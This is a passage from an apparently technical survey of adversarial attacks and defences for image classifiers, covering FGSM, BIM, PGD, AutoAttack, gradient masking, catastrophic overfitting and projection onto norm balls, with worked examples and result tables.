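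*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves a similar result for l_2 lengths. It finds that random noise must be about √n times as long as an adversarial perturbation to change a linear classifier's answer. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) covers the intermediate case, in which an attacker can choose the perturbation only within a random subspace of k dimensions, and finds a factor of about √(n/k). An attacker who controls a random 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only about ten times as long as the shortest one, and a perturbation of that length may still be too faint to see.

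Goodfellow and colleagues then argued that deep networks fail for the same reason. Until then, researchers had suspected that the networks were too nonlinear, with small pockets of wrong answers scattered through the space of images. But designers build networks from parts that behave almost linearly, because those are easier to train. The popular ReLU unit, for instance, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If a network is close to linear around x, a step designed for a linear model should work on it too. They tested this on several models:

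| Model | Data | ε | Error after FGSM | Average confidence in the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (linear, ten classes) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Radial basis function network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

Maxout units output the largest of several linear functions. Radial basis function units are far from linear because they respond strongly only near one point in the input space. The network that used them had almost no confidence in its mistakes, and this contrast supports the linear explanation. The figures are outdated as a measure of what attacks can do, since they come from small, undefended networks from 2014.

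Two further observations fit the explanation. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an MNIST digit along the FGSM direction, the maxout network's scores for the ten classes changed almost piecewise linearly with ε, and the network kept giving the wrong answer over a wide range of ε. Adversarial samples also carry over between models, which fits because models that learn similar weights should share the same weak directions. When the maxout network and the softmax model both got an input wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time.

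In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021), Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues study networks with random weights and inputs of l_2 length √n. With high probability, the output and the length of its gradient are both around 1, and the gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √n. A gradient step whose length does not grow with n is then enough to flip the sign of the output, and this step becomes tiny relative to the input as n grows. The proof covers a wide range of network widths, but training changes the weights, so it does not show that the same result holds for trained networks.

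### Objections to the linear explanation

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, reply that the count omits the original score w · x. If an image gains pixels while typical weights and pixel values stay the same, both the change εmn and the original score grow with n, so the attack is no stronger relative to the score it has to overcome.

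They tested this by enlarging the 3s and 7s of MNIST from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, about 51 times as many pixels, and training a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Getting 99% of the digits misclassified took an l_2 perturbation of length 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Dividing these lengths by the square root of the number of pixels gives a typical change per pixel of 0.164 at the small size and 0.155 at the large one, so the extra pixels barely helped the attacker.

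Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial samples. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to use only the right half. An attacker who follows the gradient to the decision boundary turns the right half grey, and by then a person could not name the class either. Linear behaviour is therefore not enough to produce adversarial samples.

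In their alternative account, real images lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, and a decision boundary can tilt until it runs close to that surface. Suppose two classes sit at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the second coordinate is always 0 in the data. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate puts the boundary at a distance of 1 from each class. A classifier with the score x₁ + 10x₂ is just as accurate on the data, but its boundary is only 1/√101, or about 0.1, from each class. Their accuracy can differ only once an attacker changes the second coordinate.

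Simon-Gabriel and colleagues defend a corrected form of the dimension argument. A network usually starts training with random weights whose typical size is proportional to 1/√n, which keeps the scores at a steady size as the number of inputs n grows. With m proportional to 1/√n, the change εmn grows with √n instead of n. The original score does not grow, so the objection does not apply to this version. They prove the √n growth for a broad class of ReLU networks at the start of training, almost regardless of how the layers connect.

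To test whether this effect of input size persists after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained similar networks at each size. Accuracy on unaltered images did not depend on size, but the l_1 norm of the input gradient grew in proportion to √n, and vulnerability rose too. Strong enough adversarial training made vulnerability independent of size but reduced accuracy somewhat.

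This seems to contradict Tanay and Griffin, who also enlarged images and saw no effect. The results probably differ because the models learned different things. Tanay and Griffin's classifier learned much the same smooth pattern of weights at both sizes. A network could do the same by spreading each original pixel's weight over its copies, but ordinary training does not make it do so. If this is right, extra dimensions give a model more ways to be fragile, and training determines how many of them it ends up with. Tanay and Griffin's experiments are consistent with this, since stronger regularisation (a penalty on large weights) made their linear classifiers harder to fool.

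Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, connect the two accounts. They estimate that MNIST digits vary locally in about 13 to 38 dimensions out of 784, and CIFAR-10 images in about 9 to 32 out of 3,072. For two-layer ReLU networks, under assumptions about how the data cluster, they prove that a larger gap between the local dimension and the full input dimension makes a network easier to attack without making it less accurate on ordinary data. The radius needed for an l_infinity attack shrinks towards zero as the gap grows.

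In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose a more recent explanation based on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. The features then overlap slightly, and an attacker can add up many small overlaps into a large false signal, much as FGSM adds up many small pixel changes. In small artificial networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, more superposition generally came with more vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only the effect of robustness on superposition, and only by an indirect measure. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. Gorton and Lewis say that there is still no consensus on the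 underlying cause.

### When a single step fails

FGSM works whatever the cause, as long as the linear approximation holds out to the edge of the ball. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) shows that the steepest step falls short of the true maximum by an amount of order ε². Halving the radius ε roughly halves the gain but quarters the error, so the step is nearly optimal in a small enough ball, but FGSM steps to the edge even when the ball is larger.

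Suppose an image has one pixel, and changing it by δ gives a loss of 1 + δ − 5δ². At δ = 0 the slope is 1, so FGSM raises the pixel by ε. With ε = 0.05, the loss rises to 1.0375, the highest value in the ball. With ε = 0.3, the highest loss in the ball is 1.05, at δ = 0.1, but FGSM overshoots that point and lands at δ = 0.3, where the loss is 0.85, lower than the original image's loss of 1.

Even when the maximum is on the edge, FGSM may step to the wrong part of it. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, observed that the loss around training images tends to curve upwards after a few rounds of training, which puts its maximum on the edge of the ball. The best perturbation δ then satisfies the steepest-step formula with the gradient computed at x + δ, but FGSM uses the gradient at x. If some entries of the gradient change sign between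 these two points, FGSM moves those pixels in the wrong direction.

In measurements on real networks, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the size of the gradient closely predicted vulnerability to many-step attacks at an l_infinity radius of 0.5% of the pixel range. At larger radii, increasing the radius further can add little to the error rate. Akhtar and Mian report figures from Kurakin and colleagues, whose FGSM attacks on ImageNet gave error rates of about 63% to 69% for radii from 2 to 32.

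*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reports that on some datasets FGSM could not fool a network on every image, even with a very large ε. FGSM's perturbations were about five times as long as DeepFool's on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and more than ten times as long on ImageNet. The comparison puts FGSM at a disadvantage because it measures length in the l_2 norm and uses a single ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. FGSM was much faster, taking 20 milliseconds per image on one MNIST network, compared with 110 for DeepFool and more than 4,000 for the L-BFGS attack of 2013.

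That speed still attracts people who want adversarial training to take less compute, but training on single steps can fail. In "catastrophic overfitting", a network trained on FGSM samples stays accurate against FGSM but suddenly loses its accuracy against attacks with many steps. Mehouachi and Jabari show this on CIFAR-10 with an l_infinity radius of 8/255. Training on l_2 steps of radius 32/255 stayed stable, but that is a much easier test, because an FGSM step of 8/255 on all 3,072 values has an l_2 length of about 443/255.

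They suspect that the problem arises when a few pixels account for most of the gradient. FGSM moves every pixel by the full ε, including those whose gradient is close to zero and whose sign is of little use to the attacker. They measure this concentration with (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)², which ranges from 1, when only one pixel has a nonzero gradient, to the number of pixels n, when all the gradient entries have the same magnitude. For the gradient (4, −2, 2, 1) it is 81/25 = 3.24 out of a possible 4. Their remedy keeps the single step but lowers p when the gradient is concentrated, which brings the step closer to the l_2 step. In their tests it gave robustness comparable to that of other fast methods, without the random noise or extra penalties that many of those methods need.

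## Many small steps inside the ball: BIM and PGD

FGSM computes the whole perturbation from the gradient at the original sample, so the perturbation can be less effective when the gradient changes on the way to the edge of the ball. BIM and PGD take several short steps and compute a new gradient before each one. A ten-step attack therefore takes about ten times as long as FGSM.

### The BIM loop

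BIM starts at the original sample x with a radius ε and a step size α, and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the input gradient at the current iterate.
2. Raise each pixel by α if its gradient entry is positive, and lower it by α if the entry is negative.
3. Clip the result. If a pixel is now more than ε from its value in the original sample, move it back to the nearest value within ε.

As a formula, with x₀ = x and g_t for the input gradient at the iterate x_t:

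x_{t+1} = clip(x_t + α · sign(g_t))

The clipping step of Kurakin and colleagues also keeps every pixel between 0 and 255.

Take a pixel with the value 100, a radius of 4 and a step size of 1. Clipping keeps the pixel between 96 and 104. The table follows it through five steps in two cases:

| Sign of the pixel's gradient | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 101 | 102 | 103 | 104 | 105, clipped to 104 |
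| Positive twice, then negative | 101 | 102 | 101 | 100 | 99 |

If the gradient stays positive, BIM ends at 104, the value FGSM would reach in one step. If the gradient turns negative after the second step because changes to the rest of the image have reversed this pixel's effect, BIM starts lowering the pixel, while FGSM would still have moved it to 104.

Kurakin and colleagues used a step size of 1 and min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, a rule they chose by rough judgement to reach the edge of the ball without too much computation. It gives 5 steps at ε = 4, 10 at ε = 8, 20 at ε = 16 and 36 at ε = 32. The number of steps is always greater than ε, so a pixel that keeps moving in one direction reaches the edge. At ε = 8 there are two spare steps, so a pixel can move one step the wrong way and still reach the edge (nine steps up and one down). From ε = 16 onwards there are four spare steps.

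### BIM and FGSM on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues compared the methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using the Inception v3 network and radii ε from 2 to 128. FGSM halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest radii. Accuracy then stayed about the same up to ε = 32 and fell slowly to almost zero at ε = 128. BIM fooled the network more often than FGSM at radii below 48, but it did not improve further at larger radii.

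They attribute FGSM's late gains to its changing every pixel by the full ε, which at large radii destroys the content of the image. People can't recognise these images either, so the original label no longer applies and we learn little about the network from an error there. BIM makes finer changes that leave the image recognisable. Their explanation doesn't cover why BIM stops improving. It probably stops because many pixels change direction during the attack and never get near the edge of the ball, so a larger ball makes no difference to them.

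Their targeted version of BIM made the network misclassify most images even at fairly small radii.

### From BIM to PGD

PGD is a more general version of the same loop:

1. Pick a random point in the ball and start there.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current iterate.
3. Take the steepest step of length α for the chosen norm.
4. If the result is outside the ball, project it, which means replacing it with the nearest point inside.
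5. Repeat from step 2 until the attack has taken T steps.
6. Restart from other random points as often as the budget allows, and count the sample as misclassified if any run succeeds.

The steepest step in the l_infinity norm is the sign step that BIM uses. The steepest step in the l_1 norm would change only one pixel, so attacks often spread it over more pixels. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) describes a version that changes the k pixels with the largest gradients.

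BIM and PGD both project onto the ball. The l_infinity ball is a cube, and BIM's clipping is a projection because clipping each coordinate separately gives the nearest point in the cube. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) describes the repeated FGSM attack as projected gradient descent. Mądry and colleagues also call it "essentially" projected gradient descent on the negative of the loss, which is why an attack that raises the loss has "descent" in its name. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) credits the PGD attack to both groups and allows it to start at the original sample or at a random point.

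In the l_infinity norm, BIM is PGD started at the original sample, and FGSM is BIM with a single step of size ε. People who distinguish BIM from PGD usually mean that PGD has a random start.

The random start makes restarts useful, because without it every run on an ordinary network would follow the same path and end at the same point. For a single run, *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) reports that a random start weakens a one-step attack and makes very little difference to one with many steps.

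### Training against the worst point in the ball

Mądry and colleagues used PGD for the inner problem of adversarial training, which is to find the largest loss in the ball. In this min-max formulation, training adjusts the network's weights to make that loss as small as possible. If the largest loss is low enough, no attack within the radius can succeed. Nobody can compute it exactly for a big network, so the method depends on how close PGD gets to it.

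Training also requires a direction in which to move the weights. To get it, the training program can find the worst point in the ball, hold it fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the weights there. Changing the weights moves the worst point, but Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, shows that the gradient does not need to account for that movement. The theorem requires a smooth loss and the exact maximum, while ReLU networks have sharp corners and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues used the method anyway, and the loss on adversarial samples fell steadily during training.

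They also found that robustness requires a larger network. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to the same class, although ordinary training worked on the same networks.

### A hundred thousand starting points

A complicated loss function can have many local maxima, points where the loss is higher than anywhere nearby, and PGD could easily stop at a poor one. To find out how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues took five examples from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets and ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the l_infinity ball around each, continuing until the loss levelled off.

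The runs ended at many different maxima. These were typically about as far apart as two random points in the ball, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90°. But the losses at these maxima were very similar, with no outliers. This held for ordinary networks and for adversarially trained ones, whose losses were all much lower. On the line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point.

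From this they conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients of the loss will find much higher maxima than PGD. If so, a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such "first-order" attacks. They compared this to cryptography, where security is also guaranteed only against attackers with limited computing power. They accepted that the ball may contain isolated points with a much higher loss, but argued that gradient methods would have trouble finding them.

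Their tests of adversarially trained networks support the conjecture up to a point:

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | – |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% | – |
| Carlini and Wagner's loss, 30 or 40 steps | 94.0% | 46.8% |

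The attack in the last row used a different loss but still searched with PGD, so it is a weak test of whether a method other than PGD could do better. The starting point also had some effect on MNIST, where using 20 starts instead of one lowered robust accuracy by 2.8 percentage points at 40 steps.

### Matching the step size and the number of steps to the radius

An l_infinity attack that takes T steps of size α can move each pixel by at most Tα. If it starts at the original sample, Tα must be at least ε for a pixel to reach the edge of the ball. If it starts at a random point, Tα may need to be as large as 2ε, because a pixel may start at one edge and have to cross to the other.

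*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) found that PGD with a step size of 0.01 was weaker than FGSM against classifiers for cybersecurity data. This surprised reviewers because PGD is supposed to be a refinement of FGSM, but the steps were too small. At a radius of 0.30, ten such steps cover only a third of the distance to the edge, while FGSM reaches it in one step. PGD became stronger as the step size grew and overtook FGSM at 0.05 and above. The paper attributes the problem to how its tabular data were scaled, but the same arithmetic applies to images.

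Current practice leaves a wide margin. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, uses 20 steps of ε/4 with three random starts on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and reports that the loss levelled off before the last step. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, allow up to 1,000 steps of the same size. The last column of the table gives the greatest possible movement as a multiple of the radius:

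| Attack | Radius | Step size | Steps | Tα/ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, Kurakin and colleagues | 8 | 1 | 10 | 1.25 |
| MNIST training, Mądry and colleagues | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 1.33 |
| CIFAR-10 training, Mądry and colleagues | 8 | 2 | 7 | 1.75 |
| CIFAR-10 test, Mądry and colleagues | 8 | 2 | 20 | 5 |
| Fashion-MNIST test, Durgule | 0.1 or 0.2 | ε/4 | 20 | 5 |
| Test of robust networks, Doldo and colleagues | 4/255 or 8/255 | ε/4 | up to 1,000 | up to 250 |

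Steps can also be too large. Suppose the loss is highest when a pixel is 1 above its original value, and the step size is 2. The change to the pixel then alternates between 0 and 2 and never reaches 1. A smaller step would get closer but take longer to cross the ball. Croce and Hein observed that the loss under fixed-step PGD usually levels off after a few iterations. Extremely small steps delay this but do not improve the results. The number of steps alone is therefore a poor guide to the strength of an attack.

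Doldo and colleagues use this back-and-forth movement to save time. With a fixed step size and no memory of earlier steps, each point depends only on the one before it. If PGD returns to an earlier point, it will therefore repeat the same loop forever without fooling the network. Their version keeps a short numerical fingerprint of each perturbation and stops when one recurs. It also stops as soon as the network gives a wrong answer, unlike the standard versions in several popular libraries.

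In tests on 12 robust networks, this method gave exactly the same robust accuracy as ordinary PGD every time. It reduced the number of steps by 42% to 92% on ImageNet and by 46% to 96% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the reduction was about 96% for two networks but less than 2% for the other two, where few cycles formed within the limit. When PGD succeeded on an image, it typically took only two or three steps.

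### Gradient masking

A defence can make the input gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial samples. This is called gradient masking, and it is the main reason to doubt that withstanding PGD is strong evidence of robustness.

Croce and Hein describe a simple case in which PGD fails. The cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the network becomes more confident. If a network with two classes gives the correct class a score 10 higher than the other, the wrong class has a probability of about 0.00005, and the gradient is smaller in proportion. A sign step still works because it ignores the size of the gradient. But multiplying all the scores by 20 raises the lead to 200 and lowers the wrong class's probability to about 10⁻⁸⁷. The usual 32-bit number format cannot hold a value that small, so the computer stores the gradient as zero and PGD stays where it is. The network still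 predicts the same class at every point in the ball, so its adversarial samples are unchanged.

In one CIFAR-10 defence, almost every gradient entry was zero. An attack using cross-entropy left its accuracy at 79.67%, barely below the 81.30% on unaltered images. A combination of attacks showed that its true accuracy under attack was at most 40.22%.

In other cases the gradient exists but leads to poor maxima. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained networks to give similar scores to an image and its adversarial version, and reported that accuracy against PGD on ImageNet rose from 1.5% to 27.9%. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, note that other researchers soon reduced a network trained this way to 0.6%. They then tested several related defences themselves. One of these, logit squeezing,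 penalises large scores during training:

| PGD attack on MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Logit squeezing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps of 0.01, one start | 70.6% | 95.2% |
| 200 steps of about 0.2, one start | 39.0% | 92.7% |
| 200 steps of about 0.2, 10,000 starts | 5.0% | 88.0% |

The stronger attacks almost eliminated the robustness that logit squeezing appeared to give with the default settings, but they lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by only about seven points. Plots of the loss around images showed many local maxima for the squeezed network, and for some images only a few starting points led to a high maximum. So the similar losses that Mądry and colleagues found are a property of certain networks, and the conjecture can fail on a network that distorts its loss. All three rows use PGD, so the result also shows how much "accuracy against PGD" can depend on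 the settings.

### APGD and AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed APGD (Auto-PGD) so that testers don't have to choose a step size. It begins with a step of 2ε, enough to carry a pixel from one edge of an l_infinity ball to the other, and shortens the step as the search goes on. Each move goes three quarters of the way to the point ordinary PGD would choose and adds a quarter of the previous move. This addition, called momentum, helps keep the search from jumping back and forth.

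At set checkpoints the attack decides whether to halve the step size. With 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step in either of these cases:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since.

After halving the step, it continues from the best point it has found. The long early phase explores the ball, and the shorter later phases search more closely around the best point.

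They also replaced cross-entropy with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. It is called the difference of logits ratio (DLR), and "logits" is another word for the scores:

DLR = −(correct class's score − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

For scores of 10, 4 and 2, with the first class correct, this gives −6/8 = −0.75. Multiplying the scores by 20 gives the same value, −120/160 = −0.75, so rescaling the scores can no longer make the gradient vanish.

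On 43 networks trained for l_infinity robustness, APGD with cross-entropy lowered average robust accuracy to 54.00%, and the best version of ordinary PGD lowered it to 54.84%. With the DLR loss, the averages were 48.53% for APGD and 50.47% for PGD. Changing the loss lowered accuracy more than adapting the step size did.

Doldo and colleagues question whether the adaptive step helps. In their tests on seven CIFAR networks, fixed-step PGD gave lower robust accuracy than APGD on five, sometimes by more than 11 percentage points. However, for one of the CIFAR-10 networks they report 69.35% robust accuracy under APGD with 500 steps and five random starts, while Croce and Hein got 61.74% for the same network at the same radius with 100 steps and one start. More steps and starts should not make the attack much weaker, so Doldo and colleagues' runs probably had a set-up problem. Their finding about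 restarts looks more secure. Thousands of restarts can expose a masked gradient, but on these robust networks, letting PGD jump to a new random point after each cycle lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points.

AutoAttack combines four attacks, available for both the l_infinity and l_2 norms:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
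- A targeted form of FAB, which looks for the nearest misclassified point.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's scores but no gradients.

A sample counts as misclassified if any of the attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published defences, 43 for the l_infinity norm and six for l_2. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure in every case but one, and in 13 cases by more than ten percentage points. For one CIFAR-10 defence it fell from 66.9% to 26.93%. The reductions were generally smaller for the l_2 networks, ranging from 0.09 to 3.92 points on five CIFAR-10 networks with an l_2 radius of 0.5.

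For the networks of Mądry and colleagues, AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy from 47.04% to 44.04% on CIFAR-10 and from 89.62% to 88.50% on MNIST. Their conjecture held up quite well on the kind of network they had studied, but it did badly elsewhere. On one defence, APGD with cross-entropy left 89.48% robust accuracy, while the same search with the targeted DLR loss reduced it to zero. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, had the best individual result on eight of the nine MNIST networks and tied for the best on the other.

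AutoAttack is still in common use. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes it as a popular benchmark and uses it at several l_infinity radii. Croce and Hein recommended it as a minimum test, to which attacks designed for a particular defence can be added.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Training on FGSM samples takes much less compute than training on PGD samples, but it can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which a network loses all its robustness to PGD at the same radius.

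Tramèr and colleagues explain how it can happen. Training lowers the loss on the samples that FGSM produces. A network can achieve this by becoming robust throughout the ball or by changing its gradient at the original sample so that FGSM steps to a harmless point, and the training objective doesn't distinguish between the two.

They found signs of this in an Inception v3 network trained on one-step attacks. The average cosine similarity between perturbations from one-step and many-step attacks was 0.13 in an ordinary network and 0.02 in the attack-trained network (1 would mean the same direction). A one-step attack on the attack-trained network gave an error rate of 26.6%, but perturbations made on a different, undefended network and transferred to it gave 36.3%. An attacker did better without using the network's own gradient, which is typical of gradient masking. Taking a small random step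 before computing the gradient also made the one-step attack much stronger, because it moved the attack away from the distorted region around the original sample.

The failure can be sudden. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at a radius of 8/255. Around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), its accuracy against PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy against FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Testing only with FGSM would have made the network look much more robust.

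Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, gave the phenomenon its name and proposed starting the single step at a random point in the ball. They tested their CIFAR-10 networks against PGD with 50 steps and ten random starts:

| Training method, ε = 8/255 | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original sample | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 8/255 from a random point | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
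| One step of 10/255 from a random point | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 16/255 from a random point | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| PGD with seven steps | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

They suggested that the random start helps because it exposes the network to a greater variety of perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion give a different reason, which is that it makes the perturbations shorter. Take a radius of 8 and a step of 10. A pixel that starts at −6 and moves up ends at 4, while one that starts at 5 would reach 15 and gets clipped to 8. FGSM would have moved both by 8. For an image of n values, they calculate a typical l_2 length of:

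√n · √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

With ε = 8 and α = 10, this length is about 7.1√n, compared with 8√n for FGSM. The linear approximation is more accurate over the shorter distance, so the single step is closer to the best one. With α = 16, the length is 8√n again, and robust accuracy returned to zero in the table above.

To test their explanation, they removed the random start and shortened the FGSM step from 8/255 to 7/255. In training runs that stopped before any collapse, this gave 45.35% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start and well above the 36.35% for full-length FGSM. They also trained a network with PGD but moved every perturbation to a corner of the ball, which removed the variety. Its robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. Both results count against the idea that variety is what matters.

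A random start only postpones the problem. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that single-step training with a random start worked up to a radius of 9/255 instead of 6/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, penalizes differences in direction between the gradients at the original sample and at a random point in the ball. This keeps the loss close to linear and prevented the collapse in their tests, but it needs extra computation.

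Mehouachi and Jabari change the norm of the training step instead. With a fixed p of 32 or more, training on CIFAR-10 began well but eventually collapsed, and on CIFAR-100 it collapsed from p = 16. With p at 2 or 4 it was stable, but accuracy against l_infinity PGD was only 20% to 40%. No single p worked well across datasets, which is why their method adjusts p for each sample. On ImageNet they compared it with plain FGSM training and with a single step from a random start:

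| Robust accuracy against PGD | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM training | 38.21% | 25.86% | 0.08% |
| Random start | 36.86% | 25.12% | 16.49% |
| Adaptive p | 37.94% | 28.35% | 19.79% |

At the smallest radius, plain FGSM was slightly better than either alternative, as expected if the loss is nearly linear there. Adapting p helped at the larger radii. In a separate benchmark, it required only about 2% more computation than FGSM training. The method reached 49.62% accuracy against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 in that benchmark, within half a point of the best single-step methods, but it also used a noisy start and an extra loss term for this result.

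## Returning to the allowed set: projection and the limits of pixel values

When PGD returns to the ball, it goes to the point that is nearest in straight-line distance, whatever norm defines the ball. The Euclidean projection of a perturbation δ is therefore:

the δ′ with ‖δ′‖ₚ ≤ ε that makes ‖δ − δ′‖₂ as small as possible

If distance were measured in the ball's own norm, more than one point in the ball could be nearest to δ. For δ = (0.4, −0.2, 0.2, 0.1) and an l_infinity ball of radius 0.2, both (0.2, −0.2, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0, 0, 0) are at an l_infinity distance of 0.2 from δ, and no point in the ball is closer. In straight-line distance the first is 0.2 away and the second 0.36, so the first is the projection.

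### A rule for each ball

Projection onto an l_infinity ball is the clipping that BIM uses. If the perturbation δ falls outside an l_2 ball, the nearest point in the ball lies on the line from δ to the centre, so the attack keeps the direction of δ and shortens it to length ε.

Projection onto an l_1 ball moves every entry of δ toward zero by the same amount, except that an entry that reaches zero stops there and the others shrink further to make up the difference. Moving any nonzero entry 0.01 closer to zero reduces the l_1 length by 0.01. But the squared distance from δ grows faster the further a single entry moves, so spreading the reduction evenly gives the closest point in the ball.

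| Ball | Length of δ in that norm | Rule | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_infinity, radius 0.2 | 0.4 | Clip each entry to between −0.2 and 0.2 | (0.2, −0.2, 0.2, 0.1) |
| l_2, radius 0.25 | 0.5 | Multiply every entry by 0.25/0.5 | (0.2, −0.1, 0.1, 0.05) |
| l_1, radius 0.3 | 0.9 | Shrink every entry by 0.167, stopping at zero | (0.233, −0.033, 0.033, 0) |

*Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) describes a standard way to find the common amount:

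1. Sort the absolute values from largest to smallest, here 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1.
2. For each position j in the list, add up the first j values, subtract ε and divide by j. With ε = 0.3 this gives 0.1, 0.15, 0.167 and 0.15.
3. Find the last position where the sorted value is larger than the result of step 2. This is the third, since 0.2 is more than 0.167 but 0.1 is less than 0.15.
4. Subtract 0.167 from every absolute value, replace negative results with zero and restore the signs.

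### The box of valid images

The altered input must also be a valid image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the valid images form a box with sides of length 1, and the attacker can use only the part of the ball inside that box.

The norm determines how much of the ball the box removes. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) gives the usual radii for CIFAR-10 as 8/255 for l_infinity, 0.5 for l_2 and 12 for l_1. With the l_infinity radius, the box affects only pixels within 8 levels of black or white. But an l_1 radius of 12 would let a single value change by 12 times the pixel range, so every corner of that ball lies outside the box.

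For l_infinity, the two limits on a pixel combine into one interval, from the larger of 0 and x − ε to the smaller of 1 and x + ε. A pixel that starts at 0.9 with a radius of 0.2 can take values from 0.7 to 1. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* that clipping to the ball and then to the box, or in the reverse order, gives the exact projection.

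In the other norms the order matters. Let the original sample be x = (0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so the first pixel can rise by only 0.1, and take the same δ as before:

| Method | l_2, radius 0.25 | l_2 length | l_1, radius 0.3 | l_1 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project onto the ball, then clip to the box | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.05) | 0.18 | (0.1, −0.033, 0.033, 0) | 0.167 |
| Clip to the box, then project onto the ball | (0.079, −0.158, 0.158, 0.079) | 0.25 | (0.025, −0.125, 0.125, 0.025) | 0.3 |
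| Exact projection onto both | (0.1, −0.153, 0.153, 0.076) | 0.25 | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0) | 0.3 |

Projecting first leaves part of the radius unused. In the l_1 case, the projection gives the first pixel 0.233 of the 0.3 available, and clipping then removes more than half of that. Clipping first uses the whole radius but distributes it badly, since the first pixel gets only 0.025 of a possible 0.1. The perturbation δ is a tenth of the gradient (4, −2, 2, 1) used earlier for the steepest steps. With that gradient, the three l_1 results raise the linear approximation of the loss by 0.53, 0.63 and 0.8.

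For l_2, Liang and colleagues show that clipping and projecting in either order always gives an allowed point, but not always the nearest one. They found that clipping first approximates the nearest point much better, which fits the table. AutoAttack's l_2 version of APGD clips first.

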